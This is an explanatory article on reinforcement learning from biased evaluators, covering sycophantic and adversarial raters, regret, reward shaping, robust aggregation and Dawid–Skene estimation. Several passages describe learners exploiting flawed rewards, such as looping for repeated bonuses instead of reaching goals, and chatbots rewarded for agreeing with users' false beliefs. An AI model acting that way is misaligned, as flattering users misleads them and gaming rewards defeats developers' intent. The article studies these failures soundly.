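# Learning from biased evaluators: how judging the source of feedback can, or cannot, recover the best policy

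## What does it mean for an evaluator to be biased rather than noisy?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, the learner, through trial and reward. The learner follows a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Each action receives a numerical *reward*, and training changes the policy to increase the reward. Since an action can affect rewards long after the learner takes it, training usually aims to maximize a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. For a chatbot, the prompt is the situation and the response is the action. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many methods for language models ignore the sequence and treat each prompt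 as a separate one-step problem, known as a contextual bandit.

The rules of a board game define the reward, but no such rule exists for much of what people want from an AI system. Writing one is often as hard as solving the task itself, as *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) observes. Developers therefore train the learner on the judgements of *evaluators*, who are people or other AI systems that assess its behaviour. The *true reward*, written R*, is the reward function that the developers would want the learner to maximise, but the learner never observes it. The same paper adds that a true reward may not exist where quality is a matter of taste. The definitions below assume that one exists.

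Evaluators can give a score, such as 7 out of 10, or they can look at two responses and pick the better one. Comparisons are popular because people often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. To turn choices into rewards, most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal reward, the evaluator picks A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the evaluator picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95%. Training searches for the reward function r that makes the recorded choices most probable, then adjusts the policy to earn more of that learned reward. Only differences in reward enter the formula, so adding 5 to every reward changes nothing. An evaluator's generosity therefore does harm in comparison data only when it favors a certain kind of answer.

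### A score in three parts

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, write the score that evaluator m gives to action a in situation s as a sum:

score = R*(s, a) + bₘ(s, a) + noise

The noise varies from one judgement to the next and averages to zero. The *bias* bₘ is the error that remains after averaging. It can depend on the situation and the action, but it stays the same each time an evaluator judges the same action in the same situation.

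Suppose a user states a false belief and asks a chatbot to confirm it. A response that corrects the user has a true reward of 0.7, and one that agrees has 0.4. One evaluator is unbiased. Another adds 0.5 to the agreeing response, so its expected scores are 0.7 for the correction and 0.9 for the agreement. Both evaluators are noisy, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The learner averages each evaluator's scores and picks the response with the higher average.

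| Scores per response | Standard error of each average | Learner picks the correction (unbiased evaluator) | Learner picks the correction (biased evaluator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 58% | 44% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 75% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 98% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | over 99.99% | under 0.001% |

Averaging a thousand scores shrinks the noise by a factor of about 32 but leaves the 0.5 unchanged. More data therefore makes the learner more likely to go wrong with the biased evaluator. With one score per response, the correction still has a fair chance of scoring higher because of noise, but with a thousand, the learner is almost certain to pick the wrong answer.

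AI judges show the same pattern. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five language models scored one another's answers to 80 two-turn questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the small model Qwen 2.5 7B an average of 5.99 (95% interval ±0.23), while Qwen gave itself 8.02 (±0.15). Asking more questions would narrow the intervals but would not close the two-point gap. At least one of the two judges must be biased, though the scores alone don't show which. *CyclicJudge* interprets Qwen's score as a sign of self-preference, since the panel as a whole ranked Qwen last. But Qwen gave all five models between 7.87 and 8.02, so its score for itself may reflect an inability to tell good answers from bad more than self-preference. *CyclicJudge* also measures each judge against the panel's average, so it can't detect a bias that all five share.

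### Truthful, sycophantic, lazy and adversarial evaluators

What a bias does to the learner depends on its form. Ghasemi and Crowley distinguish truthful, sycophantic and adversarial evaluators, and count lazy ones among the adversarial. It is clearer to keep the lazy apart:

| Evaluator | Bias | Expected score | Effect on the ranking of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | about 0 | R* | Correct |
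| Sycophantic | Grows with agreement | R* plus a bonus for agreement | Agreeable actions rank too high |
| Lazy | h − R*, where h is some cheap cue | h | Follows the cue |
| Adversarial | −C × R* | (1 − C) × R* | Reversed once C exceeds 1 |

In the adversarial row, an evaluator with C = 0.5 halves every true reward, which weakens the signal but keeps the order. At C = 1, only noise is left. At C = 2, the expected score is exactly −R*, so a learner that knew this could reverse the sign and lose nothing. An evaluator who randomly flips right-or-wrong labels with probability p behaves, up to a constant, like an adversary with C = 2p, so flipping 20% of labels keeps the order and flipping 80% reverses it.

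"Lazy" has two meanings in this literature, one a kind of bias and the other a kind of noise. Ghasemi and Crowley trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward while 80% of its evaluators penalised movement in proportion to speed. These evaluators are biased towards the easy option, standing still. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, use the word for raters who label at random some of the time. They trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, with half the training data coming from honest "helpers" and half from one kind of bad rater. With helpers alone, the classifier's error rate was 4%. Careless raters raised it to 16%, and raters who deliberately flipped 80% of their labels raised it to 31%. The careless raters did less damage partly because a random label is sometimes right. In the table, "lazy" means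 following a cue, and carelessness is counted as noise.

"Sycophantic" here describes the evaluator, though the word usually describes a chatbot that flatters its user. Papers differ on whom the evaluator wants the learner to agree with. In *Objective Decoupling*, the bias favours whatever the learner already tends to do. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, tie it instead to the prevailing consensus. In work on chatbots, the bias is mostly towards the user's own opinion, and this version has been measured. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people, who read or chatted about a personal conflict. Participants rated replies that took their side about 9 to 15% higher in quality than replies that did not. In two of the experiments, an online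 crowd had judged the person in the conflict to be in the wrong, so calling the higher ratings a bias means accepting the crowd's verdict as the truth.

Such a taste can pass straight into the learned reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) compare responses that agree with a user's error to responses that correct it. They prove that, with unlimited data and choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the evaluators' log-odds of preferring the agreeing response, ln(p / (1 − p)), are positive on average. Agreement can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. If evaluators pick the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative, because the tenth pair's log-odds are much further from zero than the others'.

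To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each of a set of such prompts and scored them with publicly available reward models. The correcting responses scored higher on average on most prompts, but the agreeing responses did on roughly 30 to 40% of them. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that biased labels were the cause, because the experiment measured the reward models and not the people who labeled their training data.

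### True regret and observed regret

Researchers judge whether a learner copes with biased evaluators by measuring its *regret*, the total reward it loses over time by not following the best policy. *True regret* (some papers call it latent regret) measures this loss in R*, while *observed regret* measures it in the evaluators' scores.

Some true regret is unavoidable, because a learner has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. *Recovering the best policy* therefore means that total true regret grows more slowly than time, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For example, if the total grows like the square root of time, it reaches about 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, and the average loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. If it grows in proportion to time, the average loss does not shrink. The learner doesn't have to work out R* exactly,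 as long as it ends up choosing the right actions.

In the example of the user with the false belief, suppose a learner receives scores only from the evaluator who likes agreement. The observed scores favour the agreeing response by 0.2, while the true reward favours the correction by 0.3. A competent learner tries both responses and increasingly picks the one with the higher score. Suppose it picks the correction in 1,000 of the first 10,000 rounds and in 3,000 of the first 100,000. Its observed regret is 200 and then 600, or 0.02 and then 0.006 per round, which looks like successful learning. Its true regret is 2,700 and then 29,100, or 0.27 and then 0.291 per round. As the learner picks the agreeing response more often, its true regret per round approaches 0.3, and it cannot detect this from the scores. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that, in general, true regret grows in proportion to time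 whenever the action with the best average score is not the truly best one.

### Judging labels or judging their source

When feedback may be unreliable, a learner can examine each label separately or assess how reliable the person or system that provided the labels has been. Researchers call these sample-level and source-level methods.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a training method for simulated robots, filters labels individually. It compares each recorded preference with the prediction of the reward model trained so far. For a clear-cut choice, the disagreement equals −ln q, where q is the probability that the reward model gave to the option the evaluator chose. The disagreement is 0.05 when q is 95% and 3.0 when q is 5%. RIME keeps labels whose disagreement is below a lower threshold, which shifts during training, reverses those above an upper threshold, and drops the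 rest. *Preference VLM* (2025) uses the same filter but sends some of the labels in between to human annotators.

The filter relies on the known tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise scattered errors. Cheng and colleagues tested it on scattered errors, flipping a scripted teacher's correct preferences at random. But a consistent bias is itself a general pattern, so a reward model may well learn it early. The biased labels would then agree with the model's predictions and look clean to the filter.

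TriTrust-PBRL, also built for simulated robots, judges the source of feedback by learning a *trust weight* α for each evaluator together with the reward (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026, *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*). The method multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by this weight. If A beats B by 2 points of reward, an evaluator with α = 1 should prefer A 88% of the time, one with α = 0 half the time, and one with α = −1 only 12% of the time. The method largely ignores an evaluator whose weight is near zero. A negative weight reverses all of an evaluator's reported preferences, so the method can learn even from a consistent adversary.

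Judging raters as a whole does not always work better than judging their labels one by one. Ju and colleagues tried both on their safety classifier. Against raters who flipped 80% of their labels, deleting suspicious labels individually cut the error rate from 31% to 19%, deleting all the data from suspicious raters cut it to 23%, and combining the two methods cut it to 12%. Against raters who submitted only subtle unsafe messages and marked them all as safe, training on the unfiltered data gave an error rate of 21%, and every method that deleted or reversed labels increased it.

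To judge sources, a learner must know who gave each label. Hosseini and colleagues need only an index number for each evaluator, and no two evaluators have to judge the same pair. But each evaluator must keep the same number across labels, so the approach can't be used on a dataset that pools everyone's answers anonymously. Each evaluator also has to supply enough labels to form a record. The simulated raters of Ju and colleagues had about ten messages each, and with ten labels, a learner can estimate an error rate near one half only to within about 16 percentage points either way. A record of who said what also doesn't show who was right. To determine that, Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable evaluators outnumber adversarial ones, whereas Ghasemi and Crowley use *audits*, which check evaluators against answers known independently of them.

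## When does simply averaging biased feedback still give the best policy?

The simplest way to combine evaluators is to average their scores and treat the average as the reward. With enough data the noise disappears, and the learner sees R*(a) + b̄(a), where b̄(a) is the evaluators' average bias on action a. Suppose first that each choice stands alone, as when a chatbot answers a single prompt. The truly best action, a*, then gets the highest average score if and only if, for every other action a,

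b̄(a) − b̄(a*) < R*(a*) − R*(a)

The right-hand side is the *gap*, the true reward lost by choosing a instead of a*. The left-hand side is how much the evaluators, on average, favour a over a*. This *gap condition* is exact because it only rearranges the statement that a* has the higher average score.

In the earlier example of a user with a false belief, the correction has a true reward of 0.7 and the agreeing response 0.4, a gap of 0.3. Suppose ten evaluators score both responses, and some of them add 0.5 to the agreeing one. If five are biased, the average bias is 0.25, so the agreeing response scores 0.65 and the correction still wins. With six there is a tie, and with seven the average bias is 0.35 and the agreeing response wins with 0.75. Averaging therefore works here as long as no more than half of the evaluators are biased. But the result depends on the total amount of bias, however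 many evaluators it comes from, so if the bonus were 2 instead of 0.5, two biased evaluators would be enough to make the agreeing response win.

Small biases also do limited damage. If the average bias on every action is at most ε in size, it can distort the comparison between two actions by at most 2ε. The learner therefore never settles on an action more than 2ε worse than the best one, though it may keep losing up to 2ε in every round.

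Where the errors fall also matters, because small errors about the two best answers can do more harm than large errors about terrible ones. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, study a related problem, in which the learner describes rewards with a linear formula that doesn't quite fit. They assume that the error on each action is at most a fixed fraction, below 1, of that action's gap, which is how far its expected reward falls below the best action's. The best action then still ranks first, because no other action can be overrated by enough to close its gap. If the fraction is small enough, regret grows roughly like the square root of the number of rounds, T. If the error is only capped at the same ε for every action, the worst-case regret is proportional to εT.

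### Biases that cancel out

A constant offset, such as adding 2 to every score, doesn't affect the gap condition as long as the evaluator scores every action equally often, because it then raises all the average scores equally. The offset can even differ between prompts. But suppose one of two evaluators adds 2 and supplies 60% of the scores for agreeing responses and 40% of those for corrections. The offset then raises the average score by 1.2 for agreeing responses and 0.8 for corrections, and the difference of 0.4 exceeds the gap of 0.3.

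Multiplying the true reward R* by a positive number k multiplies every gap between policies by k and keeps their order. When evaluators have different values of k, averaging keeps the order if the average k is positive. If a share p of evaluators reports −R* and the rest report R*, the average k is 1 − 2p, so averaging works while p is below one half. If the adversaries exaggerate and report −4R*, the average is 1 − 5p, and averaging fails once they make up a fifth of the group. Even when the order is kept, smaller gaps take more scores to detect, with half the gap requiring about four times as many.

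Biases in opposite directions can offset each other. In the example with seven biased evaluators, if the three unbiased ones are replaced with three who subtract 0.5 from agreeing responses, the average bias falls from 0.35 to 0.2 and the correction wins, even though every evaluator is now biased. This result depends on who happens to be on the panel. If two of those three leave, the average bias rises to 0.375 and the agreeing response wins again.

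Random flips below one half preserve the order of comparisons, just as they do with right-or-wrong labels. If an evaluator would pick the better response with probability q but then flips the label with probability p, the recorded choice is right with probability

½ + (1 − 2p)(q − ½)

If evaluators flip each label with probability p < ½, the observed win rate stays on the same side of one half as the true win rate q. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.3 in favor of a correction over agreement gives the correction a win rate of q = 57%. Flipping 30% of the labels lowers this to 53%, so the learner needs about six times as many comparisons to be equally sure of the winner. However, the flips must be equally likely for both verdicts. If evaluators flip 30% of the verdicts for the correction and none of the verdicts for agreement, the correction wins only 40% of the time.

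### Bonuses in problems with many steps

When actions affect later situations, the gap condition applies to whole policies. The discounted bias a policy collects beyond what the best policy collects must be smaller than the true value lost by following it. Small biases can add up. In a grid world built by Ghasemi and Crowley, the goal is worth 20, and 80% of evaluators report +10 for a "candy" square whose true reward is −0.1. The average score for candy is 7.98, so a learner making a one-step choice would pick the goal. Their standard learner still went for the candy, presumably because it could collect the reward repeatedly. At γ = 0.9, visiting the candy every second step would be worth about 42.

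Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that can't cause this problem. A *potential function* Φ assigns a number to each situation, for example a higher number for being closer to the goal. The bonus for moving from situation s to situation s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

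Each bonus contains a term that the next bonus cancels, and discounting shrinks the one remaining term to zero. All policies start in s₀, so they receive the same total bonus and their ranking does not change.

Suppose Φ is 0 far from the goal and 2 near it, with γ = 0.9. A robot earns 1.8 for approaching and loses 2 for retreating, so an approach followed by a retreat yields 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0. If an evaluator rewards the approach but forgets to penalise the retreat, the robot can earn 1.8 on every second step, for a discounted total of about 9.5. The same problem occurred in 1998, when a simulated cyclist given a bonus for heading towards a goal learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell traced several well-known practical failures to bonuses that lack the potential-based form.

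They also proved the converse, that any transition bonus without this form can make the learner choose a worse policy in some environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates this result for biases that must be safe in every environment, and allows for positive scaling and a constant offset in tasks that never end. Other biases may be harmless in a particular environment if its gaps are large.

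If episodes end, the potential must also be zero in every final state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the step before. No later step subtracts the potential added by the last one, so any that remains favours some endings over others.

### Why a constant offset can change the best policy

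Even a constant offset can do harm when the learner's choices affect how long an episode lasts. Suppose a robot's true reward is −1 per step and it can reach its goal in three steps or six. Without discounting, the short route is better, at −3 against −6. If evaluators add 2 to each step, the long route looks better, at +6 against +3. The offset is harmless if all episodes have the same length or never end, because every policy then collects the same extra amount.

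*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, includes a nearly pure version of this problem. The learner can keep moving between two situations until time runs out, or leave early. It should stay if every step earns +1 and leave if every step earns −1. An algorithm that gets the sign of the offset wrong does perfectly on one version and fails on the other.

Learning from comparisons makes the offset hard to avoid. If evaluators compare two stretches of behaviour of equal length, adding a constant to every step changes both totals equally, so the data can't reveal it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that when runs from the same situation can differ in length, learning from such totals may fail to recover the best policy, even with unlimited data and unbiased evaluators. *Learning Optimal Advantage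 from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a remedy, which is to treat each finished episode as continuing forever with a reward of zero. An offset on the ordinary steps then changes their value relative to having finished, so the data can help determine it.

### What if trainers name the action they want?

Feedback can differ completely from R* and still teach the right policy. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines Q-learning when the reward is feedback from a trainer with a fixed policy in mind. The trainer gives 1 when the learner picks the intended action and 0 otherwise. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the latest reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next situation.

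A learner that always follows the trainer's policy earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Each departure removes a term from the sum, so no other policy earns as much. Q-learning converges to the policy with the highest total under any fixed reward function, so here it converges to the trainer's policy. That policy is truly the best only if the trainer knows the best actions. Shah and colleagues leave open whether Q-learning converges when trainers judge each action relative to the learner's recent behaviour, because the feedback then changes as the learner improves.

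The argument also holds only if the run never ends. Suppose a learner is one step from a goal that ends the episode. Finishing earns 1. Stepping back earns 0, but the next step forward earns 1, and the learner can repeat this forever. At γ = 0.9 the loop is worth 4.7, so the learner never finishes. At γ = 0.5 it is worth 0.67, so finishing is better.

People's feedback does create loops like this. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) found that human trainers give more praise than punishment, which leads far-sighted learners into "positive circuits", where they keep collecting praise instead of reaching the goal. This may explain why earlier systems trained by people mostly used unusually low discount factors, and some ignored future rewards altogether. Turning the task into a continuing one, in which the learner starts again after reaching the goal, reduced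 the problem and sometimes removed it. The problem came back when the learner updated its estimates mostly for situations close to its current one.

### Good learning from a bad average

When the gap condition fails, a better learning algorithm makes things worse. Ghasemi and Crowley prove this in Proposition 1 of *Objective Decoupling*, for a one-step problem with a finite number of actions. Call the action with the highest average score a′, and let Δ be the true reward lost by choosing it instead of a*. The proof has four steps:

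1. A good learner keeps its observed regret after T rounds below c√(T ln T), for some constant c.
2. Every time it picks an action other than a′, its observed regret rises by at least δ, the difference between the highest and second-highest average scores.
3. It therefore picks other actions at most c√(T ln T)/δ times, and picks a′ in all the remaining rounds.
4. Each of those remaining rounds costs Δ, so true regret is at least Δ × (T − c√(T ln T)/δ).

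The square-root term grows more slowly than T, so true regret eventually grows in proportion to T. In the example with seven biased evaluators, δ is 0.05 and Δ is 0.3. With c = 1, the learner must pick the agreeing response at least 3,930 times in the first 10,000 rounds and about 926,000 times in the first million. Its true regret therefore averages at least 0.12 per round over the first 10,000 rounds and 0.28 over the first million. A learner that ignored the evaluators and chose at random would average only 0.15 per round.

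By the same reasoning, when the gap condition holds, keeping observed regret low also keeps true regret low. With five biased evaluators, each wrong choice lowers observed reward by 0.05 and true reward by 0.3. True regret is then six times observed regret, and if one grows more slowly than time, the other does too.

Proposition 1 assumes a learner that reliably finds the highest-scoring action, but the usual training methods for language models don't always do so. *Policy gradient* methods raise the probability of responses that score above the model's current average, and raise it faster for responses that are already common. Suppose a model gives the best response (reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 50% of the time and a useless one (0) otherwise. A simple version of the method initially pushes the model about 21 times as strongly towards the mediocre response as towards the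 best one.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can stall around a mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time, so an evaluator who wrongly gives that response a 0 can speed up learning. It also proves that overrating a response has almost no effect in a training run of limited length if the model almost never produces that response at the start, even if the error breaks the gap condition. The proofs cover a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients. In experiments with real language models, measures of reward quality that allowed for these effects usually predicted training results better than plain ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. The gap condition identifies the policy with the highest average score, but a given training run may not reach that policy.

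### Medians and trimmed means

A few extreme evaluators can ruin an average, so an obvious remedy is to give extreme scores less influence. The *median* takes the middle score, and a *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. The table shows the agreeing response's combined score from ten evaluators, without noise. Here the trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest scores. The correction always scores 0.7, so the agreeing response wrongly wins whenever its combined score is higher.

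| Biased evaluators | Bonus for agreement | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 5 | 1.40 (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 of 10 | 5 | 2.40 (wrong) | 2.07 (wrong) | 0.40 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.80 (wrong) |
| 7 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.75 (wrong) | 0.82 (wrong) | 0.90 (wrong) |

Statisticians measure this kind of robustness by the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of bad scores that can push the result arbitrarily far. A single evaluator can do this to the mean. The breakdown point of a trimmed mean is the share dropped at each end, here 20%, and that of the median is one half. As long as fewer than half the scores are bad, the median lies within the range of the honest scores, but a bad majority can put it anywhere. The median thus limits the effect of large biases from a minority but does not protect against small biases from a majority, which the mean can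 sometimes tolerate, as in the third row.

Even when fewer than half the evaluators are biased, the median can still favour the wrong response because honest scores are noisy. Suppose 40% of a large panel add 5 to the agreeing response, and each score has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The median then falls at the 83rd percentile of the honest scores, about 0.97 above their centre. This gives the agreeing response a score of about 1.37, higher than the correction's, and taking a new median every round repeats the error. The learner can fix this by averaging each evaluator's scores before taking the median. With 100 scores per evaluator, the shift falls to about 0.1 and the correction scores higher.

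In *Learning When to Trust*, Ghasemi and Crowley prove that the mean, median and trimmed mean all have true regret that grows in proportion to time when most evaluators report the reverse of the true ranking, and that no other way of combining the scores can avoid this without outside information. In their simulation, 20% of evaluators were honest, 50% gave every action a score of about 1.0, and 30% were honest in half of the situations and reversed the rewards in the other half. Both the mean and the median failed, and the median did worse.

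The unreliable majority is probably only part of the reason. A score of 1.0 for everything adds the same amount to every action's mean, so it doesn't change the ranking. The mean therefore ranks actions correctly wherever the part-time liars are honest. The median is close to 1.0 for every action, so it loses much of the useful signal even there.

### A fixed amount of corruption

Some algorithms tolerate bad feedback without knowing where it comes from, provided there isn't too much of it in total. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) is motivated by problems such as click fraud, where bots corrupt some of the data. It defines the corruption C as the largest change to any action's reward in each round, summed over all rounds. Standard algorithms give up on apparently bad actions early, so an adversary can eliminate the best action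 by corrupting the first few rounds. The paper's algorithm runs several copies of a learner side by side. The slower copies receive only a small random share of the data, and so only a small share of the corruption, and they can overrule the faster ones.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) improved on this with an algorithm that never permanently drops an action. It works in increasingly long phases, tries apparently worse actions less often, and bases each phase only on data from the previous one, so early corruption loses its influence. With K actions and total corruption C, its true regret is at most about K × C plus a term that grows slowly with time. For two actions and a total corruption of 1,000 over a million rounds, the extra loss is on the order of 0.002 per round.

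A lasting bias has no such limit. Seven biased evaluators out of ten shift the average by 0.35 in every round, so C = 0.35T, and the bound of Gupta and colleagues allows a loss of about 0.7 per round. This guarantees nothing, since even the wrong response loses only 0.3. Lykouris and colleagues measure regret in the corrupted rewards, so under a lasting bias a learner could meet their standard while always choosing the wrong response. Total corruption can also be large when the bias is harmless. Five biased evaluators produce C = 0.25T, which is also too much for a useful bound, yet plain averaging picks the correction.

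## Can reliability be worked out from agreement alone?

Averages and medians treat all evaluators alike. A learner could do better by accounting for how accurate each evaluator is, and under some conditions it can estimate those accuracies without seeing any correct answers. The theory is simplest when each *item* is a question with two possible answers, one of them right, such as which of two responses is better.

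Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, concerns voters who each pick the right answer with the same probability p, independently of one another. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% if p is above one half and falls toward zero if p is below it. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time with 3 voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. With p = 0.4, the figures are 35%, 25% and 2%.

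When accuracies differ, the majority can be less reliable than the best evaluator. Suppose evaluator 1 is right 90% of the time and evaluators 2 and 3 are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324), if only evaluator 2 or only evaluator 3 is wrong (0.216 each), or if only evaluator 1 is wrong (0.036). These add up to 79.2%, so the learner would do better to listen to evaluator 1 alone.

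### The best weights for known accuracies

If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a vote from an evaluator with accuracy p multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by p/(1 − p). Evaluator 1's vote multiplies them by 9, and each of the other votes by 1.5. If evaluator 1 votes for A and the others vote for B, the odds are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1 in favour of A. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so the best rule is a weighted vote with weights

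w = ln(p / (1 − p))

Evaluator 1 gets a weight of 2.20 and the others 0.41 each, so it would take six evaluators with an accuracy of 0.6, all in agreement, to outvote evaluator 1. An evaluator who guesses gets a weight of 0. One who is right only 10% of the time gets −2.20, so the rule reverses their vote. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, prove that no other rule makes fewer errors, even if evaluators skip some items at random.

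### Dawid and Skene's method

In practice, the learner doesn't know these accuracies. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them for patient records, where clinicians may disagree and the true answer is unavailable. Their model gives each evaluator j a *confusion matrix*, a table of the probabilities θⱼ(k, l) that the evaluator answers l when the true answer is k.

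A confusion matrix can describe a bias as well as a general tendency to make mistakes. Take a sycophantic evaluator who compares a response that corrects the user with one that agrees:

| Truly better response | Evaluator picks the correction | Evaluator picks the agreeing response |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | 30% | 70% |
| Agreeing response | 5% | 95% |

A vote for the correction multiplies the odds that the correction is better by 0.30/0.05 = 6, whereas a vote for agreement multiplies the odds that agreement is better by only 0.95/0.70 = 1.36. Suppose three evaluators all have this matrix and each response is better half the time. The majority is right on only 60% of items. A learner that knew the matrices would choose the correction whenever at least one evaluator did, and would be right on 76%. As the panel grows, the learner's accuracy approaches 100% and the majority's falls to 50%.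 Such a learner can therefore overcome a bias that every evaluator has, as long as they don't all err on the same items.

However, the categories have to match the bias. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's model to preference data for training language models, with the categories "first response", "second response" and "tie". The resulting matrices can show that an annotator calls too many ties, but they can show that an annotator favours agreement only if the agreeing response always comes in the same position.

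Dawid and Skene fit the matrices with *expectation–maximisation* (EM), which alternates between guessing the answers and estimating the error rates. Here yᵢⱼ is evaluator j's answer to item i, π(k) is the share of items whose right answer is k, and qᵢ(k) is the current probability that k is right for item i.

- Expectation step: qᵢ(k) is proportional to π(k) × θ₁(k, yᵢ₁) × θ₂(k, yᵢ₂) × …, rescaled so that the probabilities for each item add up to 1.
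- Maximisation step: θⱼ(k, l) = (sum of qᵢ(k) over the items that j labelled l) / (sum of qᵢ(k) over all the items that j labelled), and π(k) is the average of qᵢ(k).

The expectation step repeats the earlier odds calculation, using estimated error rates instead of known ones. The maximisation step counts how often each evaluator gave each answer, weighting each item by the current probability of each possible right answer.

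### One round by hand

Suppose the evaluators with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 judge 1,000 items, both answers are equally common, and each evaluator is equally accurate on both. A single accuracy can then replace each evaluator's matrix. On average, all three agree on 340 items, evaluator 1 is outvoted on 180, and evaluators 2 and 3 are outvoted on 240 each.

EM needs a starting guess, usually that the majority is always right. Evaluator 1 agrees with the majority on 820 items and each of the others on 760, so the first maximisation step estimates accuracies of 0.82, 0.76 and 0.76. The expectation step then calculates the probability that the majority is right in each case. For example, when evaluator 1 is outvoted, the odds in favour of the majority are (0.76/0.24)² / (0.82/0.18) = 2.2 to 1, or 69%.

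| Vote | Items | Majority right, first estimate | Majority right, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 340 | 98% | 95% |
| Evaluator 1 outvoted | 180 | 69% | 20% |
| Evaluator 2 outvoted | 240 | 82% | 90% |
| Evaluator 3 outvoted | 240 | 82% | 90% |

With these probabilities, the next maximisation step gives evaluator 1 an accuracy of (340 × 0.979 + 180 × 0.312 + 480 × 0.82)/1,000 = 0.78, and the other two 0.70. All three estimates have fallen, but the gap between evaluator 1 and the others has grown. In the sixth round, the method starts choosing evaluator 1's answer when the other two both disagree with it, which raises the share of correct answers from 79.2% to 90%. Dawid and Skene call EM "slow but sure", and here the accuracy estimates take some 300 rounds to come within 0.01 of the truth.

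Each round of expectation-maximisation (EM) improves the fit to the data or leaves it unchanged, but EM can settle on a solution that is better than those nearby without being the best overall. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, add that EM often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which gives an evaluator's vote infinite weight. For example, if an evaluator never called a safe message unsafe in a small sample, EM may put the probability of that error at 0, and a single "unsafe" vote from that evaluator would then overrule everyone else.

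Pullin and colleagues' software avoids this by starting each row of the matrix with the equivalent of eight imaginary ratings, 60% of them correct. A rater who got ten out of ten right would then get an estimate of about 0.82. Using 60% means assuming that raters do better than a coin flip.

### Why three evaluators are enough

With two possible answers, the learner can skip the iterations and solve for the accuracies directly. Define m = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect evaluator, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. If evaluators 1 and 2 make independent errors, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

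P(agree) = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = (1 + m₁m₂)/2

Let C₁₂ be twice the agreement rate minus 1. Then C₁₂ = m₁m₂, and the same holds for the other pairs. Two evaluators are not enough, because they supply one equation with two unknowns. Evaluators with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 agree on 58% of items, and so do two evaluators with accuracies of 0.7. A third evaluator adds one unknown and two equations, which gives

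m₁² = C₁₂ × C₁₃ / C₂₃

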